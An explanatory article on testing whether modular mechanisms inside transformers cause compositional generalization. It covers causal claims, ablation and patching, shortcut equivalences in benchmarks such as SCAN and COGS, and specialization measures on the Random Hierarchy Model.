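# Testing whether modular mechanisms in transformers cause compositional behaviour

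## Compositional behaviour, modular mechanisms and four causal claims

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models. A transformer trained on examples built from a limited set of parts can sometimes handle combinations of those parts that were not in its training data. Researchers who look inside such a network often find components that seem to specialize in different parts of the task. These components may produce the ability or only accompany it. To find out which, researchers need to change the network and observe what happens to its behaviour. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour.

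### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers updates the vectors. A layer normally contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the current vector. An MLP applies a non-linear function to each position separately, using many units called neurons.

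The residual stream is the running total at each position. Heads and MLPs read from it and add to it, and after the last layer a final matrix turns the total into scores for every possible next token. This additive design makes the experiments practical because a researcher can delete or replace what one head adds and then run the rest of the network. Labels give a head's layer and number, so L13 H7 is head 7 in layer 13.

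Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define all these operations, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one of those steps. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia, a family of open models that come with 154 checkpoints each, from the untrained network to step 143,000. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights. Runs that differ only in seed can behave alike and still differ inside, so a finding from one seed may not hold for another. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, compared ten runs of one Pythia model on subject-verb agreement (*the key to the cabinet is*, *the keys to the cabinet are*). At the end of training, about 6 neurons at the subject accounted for half of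 the model's control over the verb in one run, compared with about 58 in another.

### Behaviour and structure

Compositional generalization is correct performance on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) writes a combination as a pair (**p**, r), where **p** lists the basic elements and r is the rule that joins them. Every element and rule must occur in training, but no combination may occur in both the training and test sets.

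In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on a task with two subroutines, or parts that a researcher can state and test separately: looking up a variable and adding. The network receives assignments such as c=1, b=17, a=42, followed by a sum such as b+19, and has to output the answer modulo 59 (the remainder after division by 59), here 36. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training, whether written as plain numbers or through variables, so withholding 1+3 also meant withholding c+3 after c=1. They also kept certain variables out of certain places in the sum. The test was therefore out-of-distribution, meaning that its inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. The network scored 99.4% on the withheld pairs and 99.6% on variables in new places. In further runs, networks needed roughly a quarter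 of all pairs in training before they could add the remaining pairs of plain numbers.

None of this refers to the inside of the network, and a system can generalize compositionally without modular parts. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models, which apply a fixed transformation to the input and train only a weighted sum of the result. The transformation can be a very wide network with random weights, whose units mix all the components of the input, so no group of units is dedicated to a single component. They proved that such a model still outputs f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), a sum of one value for each component, on a new pair of components seen in training. This is the right form of answer when the task is to add up hidden values.

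The same theorem also shows the converse. A model whose input represents each item separately still cannot work out from A = B and B = C that A = C, because no sum of separate values expresses that relation. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) mentions a system that represents colour and shape separately but still calls a blue circle red because it has a strong initial bias towards red. A model can also use a mixture of methods. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) examines a translation network that got 47% of sentences with a new structure right, and identifies a subnetwork (the network with some of its weights set to zero) that got 91% right. The subnetwork relied on syntactic structure but also, in part, on a method that didn't use it.

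### Three words that come in degrees

A module is a part of a network that carries out one subroutine and that a researcher can change with little effect on the other subroutines. Modularity is a matter of degree, with no natural cutoff. For example, a head whose removal lowered accuracy by 60 points on variable lookup and 5 on addition would be more modular than one whose removal lowered it by 60 and 30.

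*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a *mechanism* as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organization. In Exoo and colleagues' network, the parts are attention heads and an MLP. The heads fetch the assigned numbers and the MLP adds them. These parts are organized so that the heads deliver the numbers to the position where the MLP adds them. Such descriptions vary in completeness. Yao and colleagues reduced subject-verb agreement in the larger model pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one head, but acknowledged that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number.

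A component is interpretable to the extent that a person can describe what it does in terms that predict its behaviour. Some of those 18 neurons respond strongly to plural subjects but respond to singular subjects no more than to words that are not nouns, so "plural detector" is a fair description. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such labels must be tested empirically, and point out that automatic descriptions of components can score well even on random structure.

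### Observing a variable and setting it

Let X be the activation of some component, high or low, and let Y be whether a language model refuses a request. P(Y | X = x) is the frequency of refusal among the prompts on which the activation happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the frequency when an experimenter forces the activation to x on every prompt and lets the rest of the network run. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how the two can come apart: an earlier layer may encode some other concept, Z, that drives both the activation and the refusal. If Z is the only such common cause, then

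P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

The formulas differ only in the last term, because observing X gives information about Z, whereas setting X does not change Z. Suppose that half of the prompts are harmful, and that the activation is high on 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the others. Suppose also that the model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the others, regardless of the activation. An observer finds that the model refuses 82% of the prompts with high activation (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 18% of those with low activation. An experimenter who sets the activation finds that the model refuses 50% of the prompts, whether the activation is set high or low.

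Decoding a concept from a model's activations with a trained classifier, or probe, is also only observation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, could decode information about adjective-noun meaning from every model they examined, yet the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on one inference test dropped from 78 in the base version to 18 in the instruction-tuned one. They note that their probes do not show whether a model uses the information. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, likewise reports that specialization correlates with generalization and adds that a causal conclusion would need interventions.

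Researchers in medicine and economics often have to rely on observation because setting the variable is expensive or forbidden. In a neural network, a researcher can overwrite any activation, but the conclusions this supports are still limited. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention on refusal shows that changing the activation changes refusal under the test conditions, but not whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal or whether the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.

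### Necessity and sufficiency

Two interventions do most of the work. Ablation removes a component's contribution by putting zero, an average or a value from another input in its place. Activation patching puts in the activation that the same network produced on a different, chosen input. Yao and colleagues turn each into a percentage. They pair every sentence with a twin whose subject has the other number, and let G be the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the original's correct verb and that of the twin's. In fully trained pythia-1b, G is +3.48 on the originals and −3.48 on the twins. Then

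necessity = (G_original − G_ablated) / G_original

sufficiency = (G_original − G_patched) / (G_original − G_twin)

Their 18 neurons and one head form a circuit, a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced G to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%. Patching in activations from the twin sentences reduced G to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

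Both words have more than one meaning. In the formula above, a component is sufficient if patching it switches the behaviour while everything else runs normally. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the circuit has to show the behaviour when a researcher adds it to some minimal network, possibly an empty one. A head that passes the patching test can fail this one because it may depend on processing elsewhere in the model.

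Redundancy makes low necessity hard to interpret. When several components can do the same job, removing any one of them changes little, even if the network was relying on it. High necessity can mislead too. Yao and colleagues excluded the first layer's MLP at the subject from their analysis because ablating it badly disrupted the network's processing in general. Such a component would score high on almost any task, so its score would give almost no information about agreement.

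### Four meanings of "responsible"

"This mechanism is responsible for compositional generalization" can express at least four claims, which need to be separated. Biologists have long distinguished different meanings of "why" in a similar way. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes up the four questions that Niko Tinbergen posed about animal behaviour in 1963, including what internal mechanism produces the behaviour and how it develops. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes a similar case from neuroscience, where progress came from splitting broad questions about mechanism into narrower ones.

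A *claim about use* is a claim that the trained network relies on the component when it produces the behaviour, such as "pythia-1b relies on head L13 H7 to make verbs agree". Ablation and patching in the trained network give direct evidence for or against it.

A *claim about function* goes further and names the subroutine that the component carries out, for example "the last MLP in the assign-and-add network performs modular addition". The evidence has to be specific to the stated computation. Showing that damage to the MLP hurts accuracy is not enough, since damage to anything upstream of the answer might do the same. Exoo and colleagues cut out the attention pattern, fed the MLP the vectors for two numbers directly, and got the correct sum for 99.94% of all pairs. Researchers can also use a proposed algorithm to predict what a particular patch should do to the output, then make the patch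 and check.

A *claim about formation* is that the development of this structure during training caused the behaviour. For example, someone might claim that language models came to continue repeated patterns because they formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Testing this requires intervening in training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports experiments that strengthen or weaken induction heads by altering the training data. These experiments show what makes the heads form, but the full claim also requires the behaviour to rise and fall with them. Evidence of this sort is scarce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms that networks end up with, and much less often how and why they arise.

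The last claim, a *claim about differences between models*, is that models with more of the structure generalize better because they have more of it. One can test this by training many models that differ in the structure and in as little else as possible. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares modular, fully connected and bottleneck networks that learn a two-dimensional bell curve, and only the modular ones generalize well to inputs outside the training range. But the modules were built in and the networks were simple feedforward ones, so the result is only weak evidence about structure that a transformer develops by itself. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) also shows, in a theoretical analysis, that modular networks generalize fully only when the modules divide the task exactly according to its structure.

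### A head in use that did not bring the behaviour about

Agreement in pythia-1b shows that a claim about use can hold when the matching claim about formation does not. Agreement is not itself a test of compositional generalization, but the same reasoning applies. At the final checkpoint, head L13 H7 alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, so the claim about use is well supported. However, earlier checkpoints show that the model did not first learn agreement through this head. By step 2,000 it already got 99% of the sentence pairs right, almost entirely through two other heads, L15 H7 and L15 H2. L13 H7 became the most important head only by step 18,000.

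The larger model had a single seed, but the set of three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in every model that Yao and colleagues followed. Tigges and colleagues had seen similar changes in pythia-160m, where the main head for producing the next item in a sequence lost that role late in training just as another head gained it. In a task that involved working out who received something in a sentence with two names, they also found that the overall algorithm stayed much the same while the heads that implemented it changed. A claim about formation could therefore be false of a particular head but true of the algorithm, so researchers have to specify which they mean.

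The opposite mismatch may also occur, where a component helps a model learn an ability but contributes little to it after training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined how 12 language models pick up a task from ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, were left intact. Yet many of the function-vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, which are simpler, help the network learn function-vector heads. They did not test this causally, because they ablated heads only in trained models and merely observed the training. A test would suppress induction heads early in training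 and check whether function-vector heads still appear.

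## Checking that the behavioural test requires composition

If removing one attention head halves a network's accuracy on unseen combinations, this shows that the head contributes to composition only if the network must combine known parts to pass the test. If a shortcut also works, removing a head that serves only the shortcut could lower accuracy just as much. Every later step of a study, from measuring specialization to patching activations, uses the test score as its measure of composition, so a fault in the test affects them all, and studying the network's internals more carefully cannot correct it.

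A model can pass a behavioural test of composition by other means. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained small GPT-2 models to combine two tokens using a random lookup table and then combine the result with a third token using another table. A learner can get unseen triples right by substitution alone. If two pairs of tokens have led to the same answers whenever the same third token followed, it can treat the pairs as interchangeable without learning that there are two tables. Accuracy on a triple rose with the amount of such evidence in the training data. Pairs with the same intermediate value formed clusters in the network's activations, and causal tracing, a method related to activation patching, confirmed that the network used these clusters. In a variant where the second token was an input to both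 tables, a network eventually got 96% of unseen combinations right even though it represented the intermediate value differently for each second token, with no common representation.

### Chained functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, examined how the choice of training and test combinations affects the score. Each prompt gives an input string and names a chain of functions, which the model has to apply in order. They call these functions "modules", but they don't mean parts of the network.

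One set of six functions manipulates strings. *Sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order, *mode* returns the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first one in a tie), *filter* keeps only the vowels, and *shift* moves each letter one place along the alphabet. *Concatenate* and *union* also use a second string. The other set is six random lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with a different one. A chain uses each function at most once, so there are 720 chains of length six. In the basic experiments, 80% of the chains were used for training and the rest for testing.

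The models were small GPT-style transformers with three layers of six heads each, and a larger version with twelve layers of twelve heads showed similar trends. Direct models were trained only on the final output, while step-by-step models were also trained on the result of each function along the way. All of them reached 90–100% accuracy when applying their training chains to new strings.

On unseen chains of lookup tables, direct models scored zero at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were almost perfect. The direct models did much better on the string functions, especially with chains of four to six. Adding an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, made the direct models nearly perfect on both sets, even though it should not make composition easier.

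### Composition equivalence

Different chains can have the same effect. Two chains F and F′ are composition equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. Suppose one chain applies filter (which keeps only vowels), then mode (which picks the most frequent letter), then sort, and another applies mode, then sort, then filter. On "banana", both give "a". On "bbba", the first gives "a", but the second gives an empty string because mode picks "b" and filter deletes it. The two chains always agree when the most frequent letter is a vowel, so a direct model that learned one of them in training can reuse it for the other and often be right without combining any operations.

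Including the identity function creates many exactly equivalent compositions. Six lookup tables and an identity can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but these compute only 720 different functions, each with seven versions that differ only in the position of the identity. A random split puts versions of nearly every function in both the training and test sets. Direct models had to be trained on four or five of the seven versions before they could handle the others.

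Pruthi and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of test chains that have an equivalent in training. If A is the set of training chains and B the set of test chains, then

δ_equiv = |{F_B ∈ B : some F_A ∈ A is in the same equivalence class as F_B}| / |B|

They found the classes for the string functions by running all the chains on 1,000 random inputs and linking any two that agreed on at least 1% of the inputs. Chains connected through these links form a class. This is deliberately looser than the definition above, to keep even weak matches out of a split that should have none. They then varied δ_equiv for chains of six string functions by swapping members of the test classes with members of training classes, which kept the size of the test set constant.

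| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Direct models' accuracy on test chains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Models do not always solve a chain that has an equivalent in training. If they solved matched chains at a constant rate, they would score about 39% on a half-matched test, but they scored 10%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the errors that remain at full overlap to equivalences that hold for only some inputs and to classes with very few members. They also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the same task, and it too depended on shared equivalences.

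Direct models' scores depended heavily on how much two chains had to agree to count as equivalent. When the threshold was 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84% on a split that nominally had no overlap, because chains that agreed on somewhat fewer inputs still appeared on both sides of the split. With the 1% threshold, they scored 4%.

### Module coverage

The second factor affects step-by-step models too. Module coverage is the extent to which each function appears in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training as in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measure gaps in coverage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the test favours things that were rare in training:

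D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

The position-wise measure compares how often each function occupies position j in the test and in training, and averages over the k positions. The pair-wise measure does the same for neighbouring functions, with all positions pooled:

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j))

D_pair = D_KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′))

Here T_j is the function at position j, and T and T′ are neighbours. If sort comes first in 10% of the training chains and 90% of the test chains, and mode comes first in the rest, the first position contributes a divergence of 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If sort never came first in a training chain, the divergence would be infinite.

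As D_pos increased, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model and both sets of functions. It fell faster on the string functions, where equivalences encourage shortcuts. The pair-wise measure mattered less for the lookup tables, where accuracy stayed high until some pairs were missing from training. Skewing the positions also reduced the number of distinct chains from 360 to 50 at the extreme, so Pruthi and colleagues trained further models on equally few chains without the skew. The skew still lowered accuracy compared with these models, though by less on the string functions. Coverage also explains much of why step-by-step models trained on chains of one length did well only on similar lengths.

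Step-by-step models also took shortcuts. On the string functions, they often gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On the lookup tables, which have no equivalences, their accuracy was the same whether or not scoring included the intermediate results.

### Equivalent programs in a larger model

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalence matters outside toy tasks by having Llama 3-8B predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several programs for the same problem. They chose nine functions with six programs each and added four of the six programs to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the functions, while keeping the total amount of data constant.

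Accuracy rose substantially as the fine-tuning data included equivalent programs for more functions, but it hardly improved on functions without one. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this pattern. Accuracy did improve on some functions that had no equivalent program, such as *minLength*. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small models because programs for the same problem can differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and the experimenters could not control coverage. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. The largest model they tested has eight billion parameters, so the result is also weak evidence about the strongest current models.

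### Rereading the earlier results

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had already compared direct and step-by-step training in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. Their chains had five positions, each filled by an identity function or one of four lookup tables specific to that position, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. Step-by-step models trained on about 100 chains could handle almost all of them, but direct models failed even after training on 2,000. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to depth. A network that produces its answer in one pass must apply the first function in an earlier layer than the second, so it may need copies of both in several layers to handle both orders. Pruthi and colleagues add that these direct models had few or no equivalents to reuse.

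The 2026 study also changes how to interpret the direct models' partial scores. Ramesh and colleagues averaged over all 3,125 chains, including those in training, so a model that had only memorized its 2,000 training chains would score at least 64%. Pruthi and colleagues also suspect that the identity functions made some chains equivalent. That seems unlikely in this experiment, because each position had its own tables, so moving an identity could not yield the same chain.

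Another of the 2023 experiments counts against the broadest version of the new claim, that direct models fail whenever a chain has a novel overall effect. Ramesh and colleagues paired 25 lookup tables with 25 reorderings of the tokens, and direct models trained on 250 of the 625 pairs could handle the rest. No two pairs compute the same function, because a string of one repeated token reveals which table is in use and a string of different tokens then reveals the reordering. Exact equivalence between test and training pairs therefore cannot explain the success. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that the models succeeded because tables change what the tokens are and reorderings change only their positions.

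Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known early benchmark, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 20,910 commands, such as *jump twice*, which a model has to turn into actions, such as JUMP JUMP. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The best scores were 99.8% on a random split and 20.8% on action sequences longer than those in training. When training included *turn left* or *jump* only on its own, the best scores on combinations with that command were 90.3% for *turn left* and 1.2% for *jump*.

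All but 102 of SCAN's commands join two phrases with *and* or *after*, and each of these has a twin that gives the same actions. For example, *jump after walk* is the twin of *walk and jump*. With 80% of the commands in training, about four in five test commands have their twin in the training set. Twins cannot fully explain test accuracy, though, because it was still about 93% with only 4% of the commands in training.

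Equivalence better explains the gap between *turn left* and *jump*. *Turn left and walk* means the same as *walk left*, which can stay in training, whereas no training command produces JUMP in combination with anything. Equivalence would also explain a pattern that puzzled Lake and Baroni. In the *turn left* run they examined, all 45 errors involved a plain *turn left* or *turn left thrice* joined to another phrase, and none involved *turn left twice*. *Turn opposite left* also means two left turns, but no other single phrase means exactly one or three. The network even got *turn left thrice and turn left* right, which means the same four turns as *turn around left*. This interpretation is after the fact, since nobody varied the overlap in these experiments. Lake and Baroni's own explanation, that the left-turn action appears in many other training outputs, also fits the gap between the two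 scores.

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that SCAN has a different weakness: a model can do well on it by moving a pointer along the command and translating word by word. They used this to explain why one network's score on *turn left* rose from 81% to 92% when they cut the connections that inform the network of its own previous outputs. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover a command from its actions, the same change reduced the score from 44% to 19%.

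*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) illustrates the role of coverage. Models trained to translate English sentences into logical formulas scored 96–99% on an ordinary test set and 16–35% on 21 kinds of new combination. Many of these combinations put a word seen in one grammatical role during training into another. For instance, *hedgehog* is only a subject in training but an object in the test, which is the most extreme kind of shift by the position-wise measure. The benchmark is designed to test such shifts, so the low scores are not an artefact. However, they may reflect how little evidence the models had about each word as much as an inability to combine words. Accuracy improved significantly when the number of examples for each such word rose from one to 100, but a transformer five times as large did no better.

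The overall COGS score also combines tests of different abilities. Eighteen of the 21 kinds of generalization put a known word into a known structure, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes as filling in fixed templates. Only three require a new structure, and Kim and Linzen's models scored at or near zero on those. A model could reach 86% without solving any of the three. The fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* score 81–84%, so we can't tell from their totals whether they can build new structures. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the output formulas also strongly affect performance.

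Researchers have reached near-perfect scores on both benchmarks, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) notes that many of their methods rely on extra training data or special architectures. An ordinary transformer may therefore not develop the mechanisms found in such systems.

### Checks to make before opening the model

1. Compare what combinations do as well as how they are written. Run every training and test combination on the same thousand or so inputs, and report δ_equiv at both a low and a high threshold. When the parts are input tokens instead of functions, the algorithm that Chang and colleagues released can find which test inputs a learner could reach by substitution.

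2. Score matched and unmatched combinations separately, and use the unmatched ones for ablation and patching. If accuracy on them is near zero, there is no compositional behaviour for a mechanism to explain, however good the average looks.

3. Tabulate how often each part occurs in each position and beside each neighbour, in training and in the test, and look for zeros. If the gap is large, a model may fail because of unfamiliar positions even though it can combine the parts. The same applies to tests that change frequencies along with combinations, as one of Liu's conditions does.

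4. Leave training combinations out of the average, and report each length and each type of generalization separately. If the prompts use identity functions as padding, recompute δ_equiv with the padding included.

5. If the model writes out intermediate results, score those too. A correct answer after a wrong step is evidence of a shortcut.

6. Give the test to a model that lacks something composition should need, as Bastings and colleagues did. If it passes, the test is too easy. If it fails, the full model may still combine several methods, as Kumon and Yanaka's translation network did, and only work inside the network can separate them.

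## Measuring specialization and comparing it with generalization

Once researchers have a sound test of composition, they can test whether networks with more internal structure do better on it. To do this, they need to quantify that internal structure. One way is a specialization score, which measures how differently a layer or head treats different parts of the task's structure. Researchers must know the task's structure to compute the score, so much of this work uses artificial grammars.

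### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of such grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each string starts as a single root symbol. Each round replaces every symbol with s new ones, so after L rounds the string has s^L tokens. Every symbol has m alternative replacement rules, drawn at random when the grammar is created. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols.

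Here is a very small example, with s = 2, L = 2 and m = 2:

- R → B C, or C D
- B → a b, or b c
- C → c a, or b b
- D → c b, or a c

Choosing the first option for R, B and C gives the string *a b c a*. Suppose a network is given *a b c* and has to predict the last token. The answer is *a*, because *a b* comes only from B, and C always follows B. The *c* alone would allow either *a* or *b*, since it can begin *c a* (from C) or *c b* (from D). Training on *a b b b* and *b c c a* would cover every rule used to produce *a b c a* without including the string itself.

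This grammar has only eight strings, but one with eight root symbols, eight rules per symbol (m = 8), s = 2 and L = 3 has about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks could learn to identify a string's root from roughly (number of roots) × m^L examples, which is 4,096 for the larger grammar. A network that succeeds after seeing such a small share of the strings must be exploiting the rules.

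### Liu's experiment

Liu trained six-layer transformers on strings from this model. The causal models attend only to earlier positions and predict the next token. The masked models attend in both directions and learn to fill in hidden tokens and identify the root symbol.

The first of four test conditions used the training strings, and the second used held-out strings from the same distribution. The third, "gen-same", used new combinations of known rules. The fourth, "transfer", also changed how often the rules occur. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) notes that all of a symbol's rules are equally likely in the original model. Liu gave some levels of the grammar a Zipf distribution, in which a few rules account for most uses, and the transfer strings had this distribution at different levels.

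The specialization score is the variance of a layer's attention across different relationships in the parse tree, which shows the rules applied to generate a string. In *a b c a*, the first two tokens are siblings, while the second and third share only the root. If a layer gave siblings an average weight of 0.6 and other pairs 0.2, the variance would be 0.04, and if it gave both the same weight, the variance would be zero. Liu describes the score in words and gives no formula, so this is only one way to calculate it.

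| Layer | Causal, training strings | Causal, gen-same | Causal, transfer | Masked, training strings | Masked, gen-same | Masked, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
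| 5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Scores on the held-out strings were within 0.01 of those on the training strings. Liu concludes that causal models concentrate compositional processing in layer 0 and masked models in layer 5. The proposed reason is that a causal model must extract structure immediately from the tokens available so far, whereas a masked model can gather the whole context first.

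Liu also tracked the average score over all layers and heads during training and described three phases. In the first 5,000 steps, the score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 as the models memorized training strings. It then stayed roughly level until step 15,000 as the models learned to handle held-out strings. Between steps 15,000 and 35,000, when out-of-distribution generalization emerged, the masked model's average stayed between 0.5 and 0.55, but the causal model's fell from about 0.6 to 0.5.

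### What the figures support

The layer scores in each column add up to 1, within 0.01, so they appear to be shares. Shares measure how specialization is distributed across the layers, but not the total amount. Layer 0's rise from 0.24 to 0.51 therefore does not necessarily mean that it became more specialized. Its share would have risen just as much if its variance had stayed the same while the other layers' variance fell by 70%.

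Liu nevertheless treats 0.51 as a measure of success, writing that the two architectures reach "comparable transfer performance (0.51)". Layer shares would add up to 1 even in a network that got every transfer string wrong. The paper has no table of accuracies, so readers can't check how well either model handled any of the four conditions.

The gen-same condition is the cleaner test of composition because it changes the combinations but not the rule frequencies. In this condition, the causal model's scores are almost the same as on strings it had memorized, and layer 1 has about twice layer 0's share. The peak moves to layer 0 only in the transfer condition, which also changes the frequencies, so the shift may be a response to unfamiliar statistics.

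Another problem is that every tree in the Random Hierarchy Model has the same shape, so two tokens' positions fully determine their relationship in the tree. Consider a head that always attends to the previous token, in a string of eight tokens with s = 2. Its average weight is 1 between siblings, 0.25 between tokens that share only a grandparent, and about 0.06 between tokens that share only the root. This head would seem highly sensitive to the hierarchy even though it does no parsing. Researchers can guard against this by using the score for such a head as a baseline, or by using a grammar whose trees vary in shape.

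The training curves also fit the proposed link poorly. While out-of-distribution results improve, one model's specialization falls and the other's hardly changes. Liu attributes the fall to consolidation, in which the other layers become less specialized as layer 0 takes over compositional processing, pulling the average down. This is arithmetically possible, but supporting it would require each layer's score at successive checkpoints, and the paper reports only the average over time. The average can't be reconstructed from the layer shares either, because six shares that add up to 1 always average 0.17. The explanation also risks making the hypothesis untestable. If a rising average means that specialization is emerging and a falling one means that it is consolidating, no curve could count against the link.

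The correlation in Liu's paper is a rough match in timing between phases of two training runs, and the paper reports no correlation coefficient. Liu writes that specialization "may be mechanistically necessary" for compositional reasoning, but the data support only the paper's later caveat that, without interventions, a shared origin in the same learning dynamics cannot be ruled out. The data also do not establish that the layers are modules, because attention variance does not show what a layer computes or how separable it is from the rest of the model.

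### Measures tied to the hidden symbols

Cagnetta and colleagues used a measure that is more specific about what a layer has learned. Two groups of tokens are synonyms if the same hidden symbol produces them, as B produces *a b* and *b c* above. Let f_k(x) be the activations of layer k on string x, let P_l x be the same string with its level-l groups replaced by synonyms, and let y be an unrelated string. The synonymic sensitivity is

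S_k,l = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(P_l x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages. A value of 0 means that the layer responds identically to synonyms, and a value of 1 means that swapping them changes its activations as much as switching to another string. In convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, sensitivity to level-l synonyms disappeared from layer l + 1 onwards. As the training set grew, it fell together with the test error. The two fell at about the same training-set size across grammars with different parameters, a far more demanding match than one between phases of a single run. It is still a correlation, although Cagnetta and colleagues also show, for a simplified network, why the same amount of data should produce both.

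*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) takes a related approach to SCAN-style commands. Its Homomorphism Error measures how far a model's hidden states are from combining the way the expressions do. The error for modifiers is low if, for instance, the same operation turns the state for *jump* into the state for *jump twice* and the state for *walk* into the state for *walk twice*. A second version covers sequences of two commands.

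Other measures also cast doubt on whether causal models compose in layer 0. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained causal transformers on a version of the grammar in which each symbol can expand into two or three others, so trees vary in shape. The test used only trees with three-way branching throughout, which make up about one in 10,000 training strings. Parley calculated in advance the lowest loss (prediction error) a network could reach using a given amount of hidden structure. The loss fell in stages that matched these values, and at each stage a probe became able to decode the hidden symbol that the stage required.

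In six-layer and twelve-layer networks, the most abstract of these symbols became decodable around the middle layer, and the second half of the network refined the prediction. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* likewise reports that early layers gather local patterns and later layers combine them. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) associates layers 17 to 27 of a 28-layer model with compositional reasoning, using measures such as the size of activations and how widely attention is spread.

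These results don't strictly contradict Liu's. Attention may follow the tree early on, while the symbols that the layers compute appear only later. Different measures may then identify different layers as "the layer that specializes in composition", so researchers need to specify which property they mean before choosing a layer to ablate.

### The Compositional Modularity Index

Researchers can also base a measure on interventions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, define the Compositional Modularity Index (CMI) as how consistently a network's intermediate representations respond when one component of the input changes. For example, replacing *jump* with *walk* might change a layer's activations in a similar way regardless of the rest of the command. They estimate the CMI with activation patching.

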